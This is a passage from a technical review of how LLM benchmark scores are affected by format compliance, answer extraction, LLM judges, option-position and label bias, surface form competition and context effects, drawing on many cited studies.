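Each figure averages four estimates, two from MMLU and two from a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each task was run with and without step-by-step reasoning. For option text, the four format-following rates were 2.0%, 2.2%, 0% and 1.6%. *S*/*v* can't be calculated when no output is valid, so Do and colleagues define it as zero in that case. On MMLU without reasoning, the true score could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.1%.

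So the 4.22% is almost no evidence about how often Mistral picked the right option, though it does reflect a severe compliance problem. In one example, Mistral was supposed to give only the option's text between two tags, but it wrote "the answer is: A. yes" followed by an explanation. The estimate can also be far too high. When the same model had to put its answer in triple quotation marks, only 0.03% of its outputs on MMLU had the right form, and the estimated accuracy was 100%.

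### How often invalid answers are right

Testers can check the assumption behind the correction by reading the rejected answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models with one to eight billion parameters the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. They extracted answers from the same outputs both by searching for patterns such as "The answer is: B" and by using xFinder, a language model trained to identify the final answer in a response.

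When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the patterns gave an average score of 57.6% and found no answer in 8.2% of the outputs. The bounds are therefore 57.6% and 65.8%. The correction gives 62.7%, while xFinder gave 60.3%. If xFinder agreed with the patterns wherever they found an answer, about a third of the answers they missed were right, compared with 63% of the others, and the correction was 2.4 points too high.

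The scoring method also affects what a tester would conclude about reasoning. When the answers were scored with the patterns, the models got 57.7% if they had to answer in a fixed format and 57.6% if they reasoned first, so reasoning seemed to make no difference. With xFinder, reasoning first raised the score from 58.0% to 60.3%.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) provide much more data, from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which they extracted with a search pattern. They compared the resulting scores with the verdicts of a large LLM judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, and calculated how many points each model lost because the pattern found no answer. Dividing this loss by the share of outputs with no extractable answer gives the share of those outputs that the judge marked correct.

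| Model and benchmark | Outputs with no extractable answer | Points lost as a result | Share of those outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 25.4% | 24.2 | 95% |
| Llama-3 70B, MATH (competition problems) | 92.1% | 71.5 | 78% |
| OLMo-3 32B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | 22.3 | 44% |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 18.5% | 2.4 | 13% |
| Apertus 8B, AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0% |

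The range is too wide for any single assumption about invalid answers to suit all these cases. On MATH alone, most of the larger Llama model's unreadable answers were right, while most of the smaller model's were wrong. At least 21% of the smaller model's readable answers were right, compared with 13% of its unreadable ones, so the correction would overestimate its score.

### Where compliance is still a problem

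Most of these models can now follow a simple format on a multiple-choice test. For 28 of the 36 models, fewer than 3% of the MMLU outputs had no answer that the pattern could find. The other eight models all have three billion parameters or fewer. The pattern failed most often on SmolLM2-135M (97.6% of outputs) and EuroLLM-1.7B (94.1%).

On mathematics the failures are more common, affect large models too, and rise with the difficulty of the problems. For Qwen-3 32B, the pattern found no answer in 0.1% of outputs on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, 6.3% on MATH and 50% on AIME 2024. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues cut outputs off at 2,048 tokens, so some long solutions probably stopped before the final answer. But the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, because Ministral-3 14B gave no extractable answer to 28 of the 30 AIME problems, and the judge found the right answer in 15 of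 those outputs.

A scoring rule must find the answer in a model's output and then match it to the reference. Many correct answers fail at the second step. One model ended its solution with "Final answer:" followed by the LaTeX code for a boxed 45, and the rule marked it wrong even though the reference was 45. On questions about a passage, the pattern found an answer in nearly every output of Gemma-3 27B, but the model lost 28.7 points because its answers were often wordier than the reference.

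The earlier bounds do not cover such errors, because they hold only if the rule marks every valid answer correctly. For Gemma-3 27B on these passages, the two bounds are almost equal, and the true score is 28.7 points above both. Matching errors also distort comparisons between models. On the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, only 0.5 of them from missing answers, and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Gemma-3 4B lost almost nothing and rose about six places.

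### First-token answers and written answers

Log-probability scoring avoids both problems, but it may return a different option from the one the model would have written. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two differ in six chat models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families. They compared the option letter most likely to be the first token of the reply with the option the model chose in its full reply.

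On 414 survey questions about public issues, the written and first-token answers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 differed in up to 66.2% of cases. On MMLU they differed in 51.4% of cases, and the model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. The answers can differ even when the scores are similar. Mistral-7B v0.1 scored 52.0% and 51.2%, although its two answers differed on 15.1% of the questions.

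Some of the mismatches were refusals. The small Llama-2 model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but first-token scoring still returned a letter. Others came from the prompt. When the survey instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama-2 model, compared with 32% when the model was told to begin with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Scoring written answers instead of first tokens can therefore remove part of a preference for a label, as well as any compliance problem.

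These models are old, but later ones show a milder form of the same mismatch. Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 responses, then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each automatic method agreed with those readings. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. First-token scoring reached 0.94 when the prompt fixed the answer format, but only 0.75 when it did not.

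### Does an LLM judge remove prompt sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to scoring and consider the models themselves fairly stable. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the answers both with a conventional method and with an LLM judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the model's written answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

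On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical order. For the four open models, the average correlation was 0.30 under conventional scoring and 0.92 under the judge. Two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B v0.1, also became much more stable under the judge, so the improvement is not limited to recently trained models.

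Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark the written answers of one model per benchmark, on 50 questions under all 12 templates. The last column below gives the share of questions that the model got right under every template or wrong under every template.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Rank correlation, conventional | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
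|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | log-probability | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | log-probability | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | log-probability | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | rules that simplify and compare formulas | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The three multiple-choice results do not isolate compliance, because the conventional method there was log-probability scoring, which leaves no invalid outputs. The judge scored the text that the model wrote instead of the probabilities of the options. That switch removes errors in reading the answer, but it also removes any label preference that appears only in the probabilities.

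The templates make such a preference plausible. Five of the 12 included an instruction to give the choice in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the label. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so if the scoring program compares the labels at that point, it does so before the model would give its answer. A weak preference for one label could then decide the result. Hua and colleagues did not separate this effect from the others, which they could have done, for instance, by also scoring the written multiple-choice answers with a strict pattern.

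NarrativeQA and MATH are cleaner comparisons because both methods score written answers. NarrativeQA asks about long stories, and the conventional rule there counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Using a judge instead made the rankings much more consistent. On MATH, where the rules could match equivalent formulas, the judge made no difference. These results support the narrower claim that crude matching rules, but not good ones, create instability.

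The human marks are also evidence against the models being stable. On GPQA, Gemma-2 answered 48% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because the models always wrote their most probable token. Average accuracy can still stay steady, because gains and losses cancel out. If half of 1,000 questions switched between right and wrong at random from one template to the next, accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. A low standard deviation is therefore much more reassuring to someone who wants an average score than to someone who relies on individual answers.

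### Are LLM judges too lenient?

A judge that passes wrong answers would also make scores look stable. In the extreme case, if it passed everything, every template would score 100%. It is possible to work out how lenient a judge would have to be to produce the result for Gemma-2. Suppose it passes all right answers and a fixed share *f* of wrong ones. The measured score *M* is then

$$M = T + f(1 - T) = 1 - (1-f)(1-T)$$

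so the judge shrinks the standard deviation of the true scores by a factor of 1 − *f*. To shrink it from 0.28 to 0.005, the judge would have to pass about 98% of wrong answers, and every measured score would be at least 98%. Gemma-2's average was 90%. Uniform leniency therefore can't explain the result, although a judge that was more lenient with some templates than with others could still hide some variation.

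Direct checks of the judge also gave good results for multiple choice. Hua and colleagues told their human markers to count ambiguous answers as wrong, and the judge still agreed almost perfectly with their majority verdict, with a kappa of 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and GPQA and 1.00 on OpenbookQA. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores barely changed. The Gemini judge also marked its own answers slightly lower than the GPT judge did, so it did not favour them.

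On NarrativeQA, the kappa between the judge and humans was only 0.67. The humans agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.69, so the difficulty seems to be deciding what counts as a right answer about a story. The improvement in rank correlation on this benchmark is therefore less certain than the one on ARC-Challenge. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's errors were mostly lenient or strict.

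Leniency is a more serious problem for models that extract an answer without seeing the reference answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one option but the conclusion named another, and 1,000 more that argued for several options. Human readers had treated such responses as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder model rejected 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those that argued for several options.

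xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that chose no option. With one such prompt on ARC-Challenge, xFinder named an option in 67.6% of cases, and 82.3% of these options were correct, so a tested model that had answered nothing would have scored about 56%. These cases are artificial, and on ordinary responses xFinder on average agreed with people better than search patterns did. Its agreement was weakest when the models reasoned at length, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.97 between human readers.

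A judge's reliability also depends on its size and training. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 14B gave the same verdict as the reference judge on 98.6% of MMLU answers. Qwen-3 0.6B did so on 50.2%, compared with 88.1% for the simple search pattern. The 14B model agreed with the reference judge on only about 81% of answers in two of the tests that ask questions about a passage. Training can make up for small size. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model classified 35% of survey answers correctly before being trained on 1,000 labelled examples and 99% afterwards.

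The reference judge agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved answers that a reader could reasonably mark either way, and human reading errors were about as common as the judge's. But an overall agreement rate can be high simply because most answers are easy to mark. A tester who uses a judge to rescore invalid answers should have people check a sample of those answers separately, since the corrected score depends on them.

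## Measuring what a model prefers before it sees the question

To measure a base-rate preference, the tester has to change the input instead of the scoring rule. The usual methods are to remove the question, reorder the options, or use a context that favours no answer. Testers have used these methods to measure preferences for labels such as "A", for certain wordings of an answer, and for words in free text.

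### Removing the question

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured how strongly five models favoured each answer letter when there was nothing to answer. Their control prompt offered four options, each the word "choice", and ended where the answer letter should come. They ran it with all 24 orders of the four letters so that no letter benefited from its position in the list. A letter's base-rate probability is its average probability across these orders. They avoided an empty prompt because a model might produce "A" as the English article.

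All five models favoured A in the control prompts, which contained no question. GPT-2 also chose A for almost every real MMLU question, so it was nearly always right when A was correct and nearly always wrong otherwise. But the accuracy of two Llama models hardly depended on which letter was correct. A preference measured without a question may therefore have little effect on how a model answers real questions.

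Moore and colleagues built Nvr-X-MMLU, a set of four rearranged copies of MMLU, to expose such preferences. In the copy called Nvr-A, the right answer is never labeled A and is equally likely to be labeled B, C or D. Each of the other three copies excludes one of B, C and D in the same way. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four copies.

| Test set | A model that always answers A | GPT-2 |
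|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MMLU | about 23% | 23.1% |
| Nvr-A | 0% | 0.7% |
| Nvr-B | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| Nvr-C | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Nvr-D | 33.3% | 32.4% |

The four copies show that GPT-2 answers A almost regardless of the question, although on ordinary MMLU it appears to guess at random. Its Nvr-X-MMLU score is 0.7%. Mistral-7B's score fell from 39.3% on MMLU to 27.3% on Nvr-X-MMLU, while Llama 3's fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%.

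The lowest of a model's four accuracies, which Moore and colleagues present as a better measure of its knowledge, penalises a default preference instead of removing its effect. For example, two models might each be able to answer 30% of the questions without guessing. On the rest, one always answers A and the other chooses evenly among the four options. They would score 30% and 47.5% on Nvr-X-MMLU, but about 46% and 47.5% on ordinary MMLU, which compares their knowledge more fairly in this case. The gap between a model's four accuracies is a good sign of a label preference, but the lowest accuracy is hard to compare between models.

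Moore and colleagues also tried to stop the letters from competing for probability. They put each letter into the prompt, as in "answer choice A is the", and compared the probability that the next word was "best". This weakened the link between base rates and accuracy in most models, but all five still clearly preferred some labels, and only Llama 3 scored above chance on Nvr-X-MMLU. The models are now old, and none was much larger than ten billion parameters. They were also tested without the solved examples that MMLU testers usually include.

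### Moving the right answer

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the position of the right answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied selection bias in 20 models. LLaMA-30B's score on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 was 14 points ahead of LLaMA-30B in the original order but 3 points behind it when every right answer was A.

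Zheng and colleagues tested whether the bias came from an option's letter or its place in the list. They compared GPT-3.5's accuracy across questions grouped by their correct letter. The standard deviation between groups was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they scrambled the labels, so that "B" could stand beside any option, and 1.0 when they removed the labels. They concluded that the letters were the main cause. However, removing the labels also changed the answer format, because the model had to write out a whole option.

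They then proposed a way to remove the preference. They assume that the probability a model gives to label *d* is proportional to a prior for the label times a belief about the option *o* that carries it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{belief}}(o)$$

Suppose the tester runs a question in *n* orders, chosen so that every option carries every label once. If the tester averages the logarithm of each label's probability over these orders, the belief terms add the same amount to every label. Only the prior can make the averages differ:

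$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d \mid \text{order } k)\right)$$

This extends the calculation of β to more than two answers. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divide it out of the model's probabilities on the rest, so the method needs access to those probabilities. For hosted models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that varying the order of the options is the only workable remedy, because telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias.

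### Selection bias in models of 2025 and 2026

Selection bias has almost disappeared on questions that a strong model can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* shuffled the options of 1,037 law school admission questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by no more than two points. Two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, with about as many gains as losses. No model chose any letter significantly more often than the others. This is better evidence against a position preference than the balance of gains and losses, which shuffling would also produce in a model that favoured C.

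A model may still have a strong default preference that has no effect when it knows the answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed only the four options, without the question. He used 8,128 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, after removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Score without the question | Score expected from position habit |
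|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% | 25.0% |

The last column is the sum, over the four positions, of how often the model picks each position times how often the right answer is there. Llama's score is slightly above chance only because A is right in 29% of these questions. GPT-5.6 and Gemini have almost no preference for any position, but they pick the right option about half the time without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no evidence that they had memorised the exam. They may be picking the option that reads like real law.

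Hiding the question isolates a model's default preference only if the answer options carry no information. Ovcharov checked this by placing the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If content played no part, accuracy at each position would equal the share of times the model picked that position, and the four accuracies would add up to 100%. For Sonnet 4.6, accuracy ranged from 12.2% in the first position to 65.0% in the last, and the total was 143%, so the model had a strong position habit but also used the content. For GPT-5.6, the total was 201%.

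His results also conflict with Zheng and colleagues' explanation of the cause. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so it avoided the position whatever the label. The labels did affect how often it picked the last option, which ranged from 31.0% to 47.7%. Position preferences also affect how models write tests. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the right answer at A and Qwen3 models at B. Removing the labels made the models favour the first position more.

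The size of the bias can also vary with the items. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models for decisions in scenarios about nuclear weapons and randomised the order of the options. On one set of two-option items, a GPT model picked the second option in 61.8% of 6,704 answers. On another set it picked the second in 49.9% of 4,265. Researchers therefore can't safely use a position preference measured on one test to correct scores on another.

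### Why the right answer can have a low probability

When the tester ranks whole answers instead of letters, the model's preferences between wordings affect the result. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", although both express the right idea. This effect, called surface form competition, can make the right option lose to a wrong one with a more common wording.

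Holtzman and colleagues therefore rank answers by how much the question raises their probability. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. Since *P*(*x*) is the same for every option, ranking the options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable each makes the question. Every option is then scored on the same words, those of the question, so an option is no longer penalized for rare wording.

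The difficulty is *P*(*y*), the probability of the answer with nothing before it. Estimates of it "vary wildly", because developers do not train models to produce isolated fragments. Holtzman and colleagues replace it with the answer's probability after a short phrase typical of the task. The result is domain-conditional PMI, whose logarithm they drop here because it doesn't affect the ranking:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{domain})}{P(y \mid \text{domain})}$$

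In one of their examples, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" and the typical phrase is just "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM", and the division reversed the order. Invented figures show how:

| Answer | Probability after "The bar closed because" | Probability after "because" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | 8 in a million | 4 in a million | 2 |
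| it was 3 AM | 2 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 20 |

For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. Competition between wordings may not explain the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, by swapping the two halves of each item so that the model scored the same sentence after each option. Removing the competition should have improved plain ranking, but the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, compared with 89.2% for domain-conditional PMI. The swapped sentences may have been less natural, which would hide part of the benefit.

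### When dividing by the baseline overcorrects

Dividing by the baseline discards useful evidence if common answers are more often right. On ARC-Easy, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the right answers were stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, a machine wrote the wrong endings. Many of them are odd even without the passage, so a low baseline probability is a good reason to reject an ending.

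The ratio also arithmetically favours rare answers. An answer with a baseline of 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.67, while one with a baseline of 1% can rise by a factor of 100. Suppose a question raises "yes" from 60% to 95% and "perhaps" from 1% to 4%. The ratios are about 1.6 and 4, so the method picks "perhaps", even though the model gives "yes" a probability of 95%.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, correct for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible. With *C* for whatever the prompt reveals about the options, their measure is

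$$\text{NPSQ} = \frac{\log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid C)}{-\log P(y \mid C)}$$

It is 0 if the question changes nothing and 1 if the question makes the answer certain. In the example, "yes" gets 0.90 and "perhaps" 0.30.

Cho and colleagues also measured how often the options influence a model's choice more than the question does. They scored every option with the question and again with an empty string in its place. They counted a decision as driven by the options if more than half of the score gap between the model's two highest-ranked options was present without the question. This was true for roughly 20% to 40% of decisions when the prompt listed the options, and for 50% to 60% when the model ranked answers that the prompt did not list. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

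The question may have favoured the same option in those cases, so these figures do not mean that the models ignored it. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between letters on MMLU, 60% of its option-driven decisions were right, compared with 70% of the others. When it ranked unlisted answers, 32% of its option-driven decisions were right, compared with 59% of the others. Removing the influence of the options therefore raised scores for unlisted answers and slightly lowered scores for listed ones.

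The clearest case for a correction comes from a test with absurd options. Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong ending in each HellaSwag item with "Hello, everyone." Llama 3.1 8B chose that ending 93% of the time under plain probability ranking and less than 0.2% of the time with NPSQ.

### American English as the default in free text

Open generation has no options to permute, so the tester compares a prompt that doesn't mention the feature of interest with one that does. Nayeem and Rafiei did this for American and British English. They used 300 encyclopedic questions that people had typed into a search engine and 300 informal ones from Reddit, and excluded any that contained a word from their list of 1,813 American–British pairs.

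Their measure, DiAlign, splits an answer into overlapping sequences of two to five words and looks up how common each is in American and in British books, so it captures more than spelling. A sequence four times as common in American books as in British ones adds 2 points of American evidence (log₂ 4 = 2). DiAlign then gives more weight to clear differences and listed words. An answer counts as American if its American evidence outweighs its British evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as American.

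| Model | Encyclopedic, "English" | Encyclopedic, "British English" | Informal, "English" | Informal, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
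| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 38.7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| Velvet-2B | 72.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 38.0 |

The models' defaults are similar, at 66% to 79% American, although their developers come from six countries. The training text is a likely reason, since 72% to 80% of the documents that Nayeem and Rafiei sampled from six large training collections were American by the same measure. Asking for British English moved the three smallest models by only 3 to 8 points and the other seven by 24 to 42.

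The remaining 45% American share is harder to interpret than the shift, because Nayeem and Rafiei did not have British people answer the same questions. Some short answers by British writers would probably count as American too, so GPT-4o did not necessarily fail to comply in all of those answers.

Models give the British version of a sentence a lower probability, which is cleaner evidence of the default. This gap was larger in the post-trained version than in the base version for all five model families. In StableLM-2, it rose from 0.21 to 0.40 in log-probability per token. Post-training may have strengthened the default, though the two versions of a model can differ in other ways.

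### Rare words and grammar

A model's preference for common words does not necessarily distort every measurement based on probabilities. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They rebuilt all 67 types of pair in BLiMP, an established grammar test, with common, rare and very rare words (those occurring less than once in six million words of text).

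In seven base models, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. If these are natural logarithms, words became about 13 times less probable on average. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare sets, from 75.7–78.6% to 73.9–77.7%. Both sentences in a pair usually contain the same rare words, so most of the penalty cancels when the tester compares them. It can't cancel when the answers are "lift" and "elevator", because only one answer contains the rarer word.

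The exceptions are pairs that require knowledge of a particular word. Rejecting "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that "flounce" normally takes no object. On one set of such passive sentences, accuracy fell by 14 points on average. Some of these items were also hard for people. In the types of pair where model accuracy fell, when three native speakers chose a sentence, they picked the intended one 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They were also twice as likely to say they couldn't decide when the words were very rare.

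### Is there a neutral prompt?

All these methods compare a model's answer with a baseline that is itself a prompt. An empty prompt is rarely neutral, because the probability of "A" then reflects its use as an article rather than as an answer label, and the probabilities of whole phrases become unreliable. Even a sentence on its own is an unusual input for a chat model. When White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, the post-trained version of Gemma-4-31B scored 58.9% and the base version scored 77.4%. The post-trained version scored 88.3% when they instead asked whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

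More detailed prompts add their own assumptions. "Answer in English" seems neutral between British and American English, but the questions that follow it may concern American subjects and so favour American phrases. Similarly, Vo and colleagues found that most strong defaults in arbitrary choices did not persist when the scenario changed. Some defaults also change when the model has to answer in JSON. A default is therefore always relative to a type of prompt, and testers should report which type they used.

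Some measurements are still fairly stable when the prompt is reworded. Ovcharov removed the question from 400 of his test items and ran them with five prompt wordings. GPT-5.6 scored between 46% and 52%, Sonnet 4.6 between 31% and 34%, and Amazon's Nova Pro between 22% and 27%, so the order of the models never changed. To correct a score, the most defensible baseline is the test prompt with only the question removed, provided that the options don't give the answer away. A tester who can put every option in every position, or test each word in contexts that favour it and contexts that don't, can average the log-odds to get a midpoint like β without a neutral prompt.

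## Changing the context while the answer format stays fixed

To measure a context effect, a tester keeps the question, answer format and scoring rule the same and changes only the surrounding text. If the share of valid responses also stays the same, compliance can't explain a change in the answers. The tester still has to decide whether the answers should have changed, and then check whether they changed for the right reason.

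### Relevant and irrelevant context

A context is relevant if a well-informed person would take it into account when answering. In the lift example, the guest's city is relevant but the name of her hotel room is not.

Much research uses a narrower definition, in which a context is relevant only if it contains the information needed for the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Llama See, Llama Do* that this groups very different texts together. Suppose a model has to complete "Greece is located on the continent of". The sentences "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" (which is false) and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" all lack the needed information, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

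Some texts of this kind even help. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" was added before the prompt, the top completions became "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language.

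Relevance also depends on the task. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* that a model summarising a news article should follow the article, while a model judging the article's objectivity may need what it learned in training. Before running the test, the tester therefore has to decide which answer each context should produce.

### The persuasion score

The simplest measure of a context effect is how often the model's answer changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the probabilities of all possible answers instead, which can reveal a shift even when the most probable answer stays the same. For a question *q*, a context *c* and possible answers *a*, the persuasion score is

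$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{P(a \mid c, q)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers with and without the context. It is zero if the context changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The susceptibility score averages it over contexts, weighted by how common each context is:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

A question with high susceptibility is one on which contexts easily move the model.

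In the lift example, the model wrote "elevator" 95% of the time with no city, 60% of the time for London and 98% for Chicago. The persuasion score of the London context is

$$0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.95} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.05} = -0.28 + 0.83 \approx 0.56$$

The same calculation gives 0.01 for Chicago, because the default already strongly favours "elevator" and the context can increase that preference only slightly. If the two contexts are equally common, the susceptibility is 0.28.

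These figures depend on the baseline. Du and colleagues formally define *P*(*a* | *q*) as the model's average answer over all contexts, not its answer to the bare question. If London and Chicago are the only contexts, that average is 79% "elevator". London then scores 0.09 and Chicago 0.16, which reverses their order. A persuasion score is hard to interpret unless the paper states its baseline.

Du and colleagues applied the scores to six Pythia models, a family of small open models, using questions on 122 topics such as capitals and official languages. They counted a context as relevant if it mentioned the person or place in the question. Depending on the model, relevant contexts were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones for 95–100% of the topics with open questions and 83–100% with yes/no questions. Context also seemed to change answers less when the model had a strong default.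 In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, questions about real people and places were significantly less susceptible than questions about invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics.

Du and colleagues found that adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly for yes/no questions. They suspect that the model may simply associate "definitely" with "Yes". If so, a context can score as persuasive because of one word in it rather than the information it gives. They also used only next-token probabilities, which can mix up two answers that begin with the same token.

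### Adding a direction

The persuasion score is never negative, so it can't show whether a context moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. Nguyen and colleagues add a target, σ, which is the distribution of answers that the tester has in mind. Their targeted persuasion score is

$$\rho = W\big(P(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(P(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big)$$

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved between answers to make one distribution match the other. The tester sets the weight for each pair of answers. The score is positive if the context brings the model closer to the target.

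In the simplest version, all wrong answers are equally far from the target. The score is then the change in the target's probability, which can range from −1 to 1. With "lift" as the target, London scores 0.35 and Chicago −0.03.

The penalty for each wrong answer matters when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, the target is 9, and a positive review moves its rating from 2 to 7. The simple version of the score is zero because the model never answers 9. If the penalty is the difference in rating divided by 9, the distance from the target falls from 7/9 to 2/9, and the score is the size of that drop, about 0.56.

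Nguyen and colleagues used this version to give Qwen-2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review of the same film. The negative review influenced the answers more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle, an effect that was not visible in the ratings themselves.

They also found that some relevant contexts had little effect. Qwen-2.5-7B had to place sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale. Detailed definitions of the terms moved its answers towards the experts' by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. Five solved examples moved its answers on economic issues slightly away from the experts', by 0.072. The method needs a finite list of possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to open generation.

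### Contexts that should change the answer

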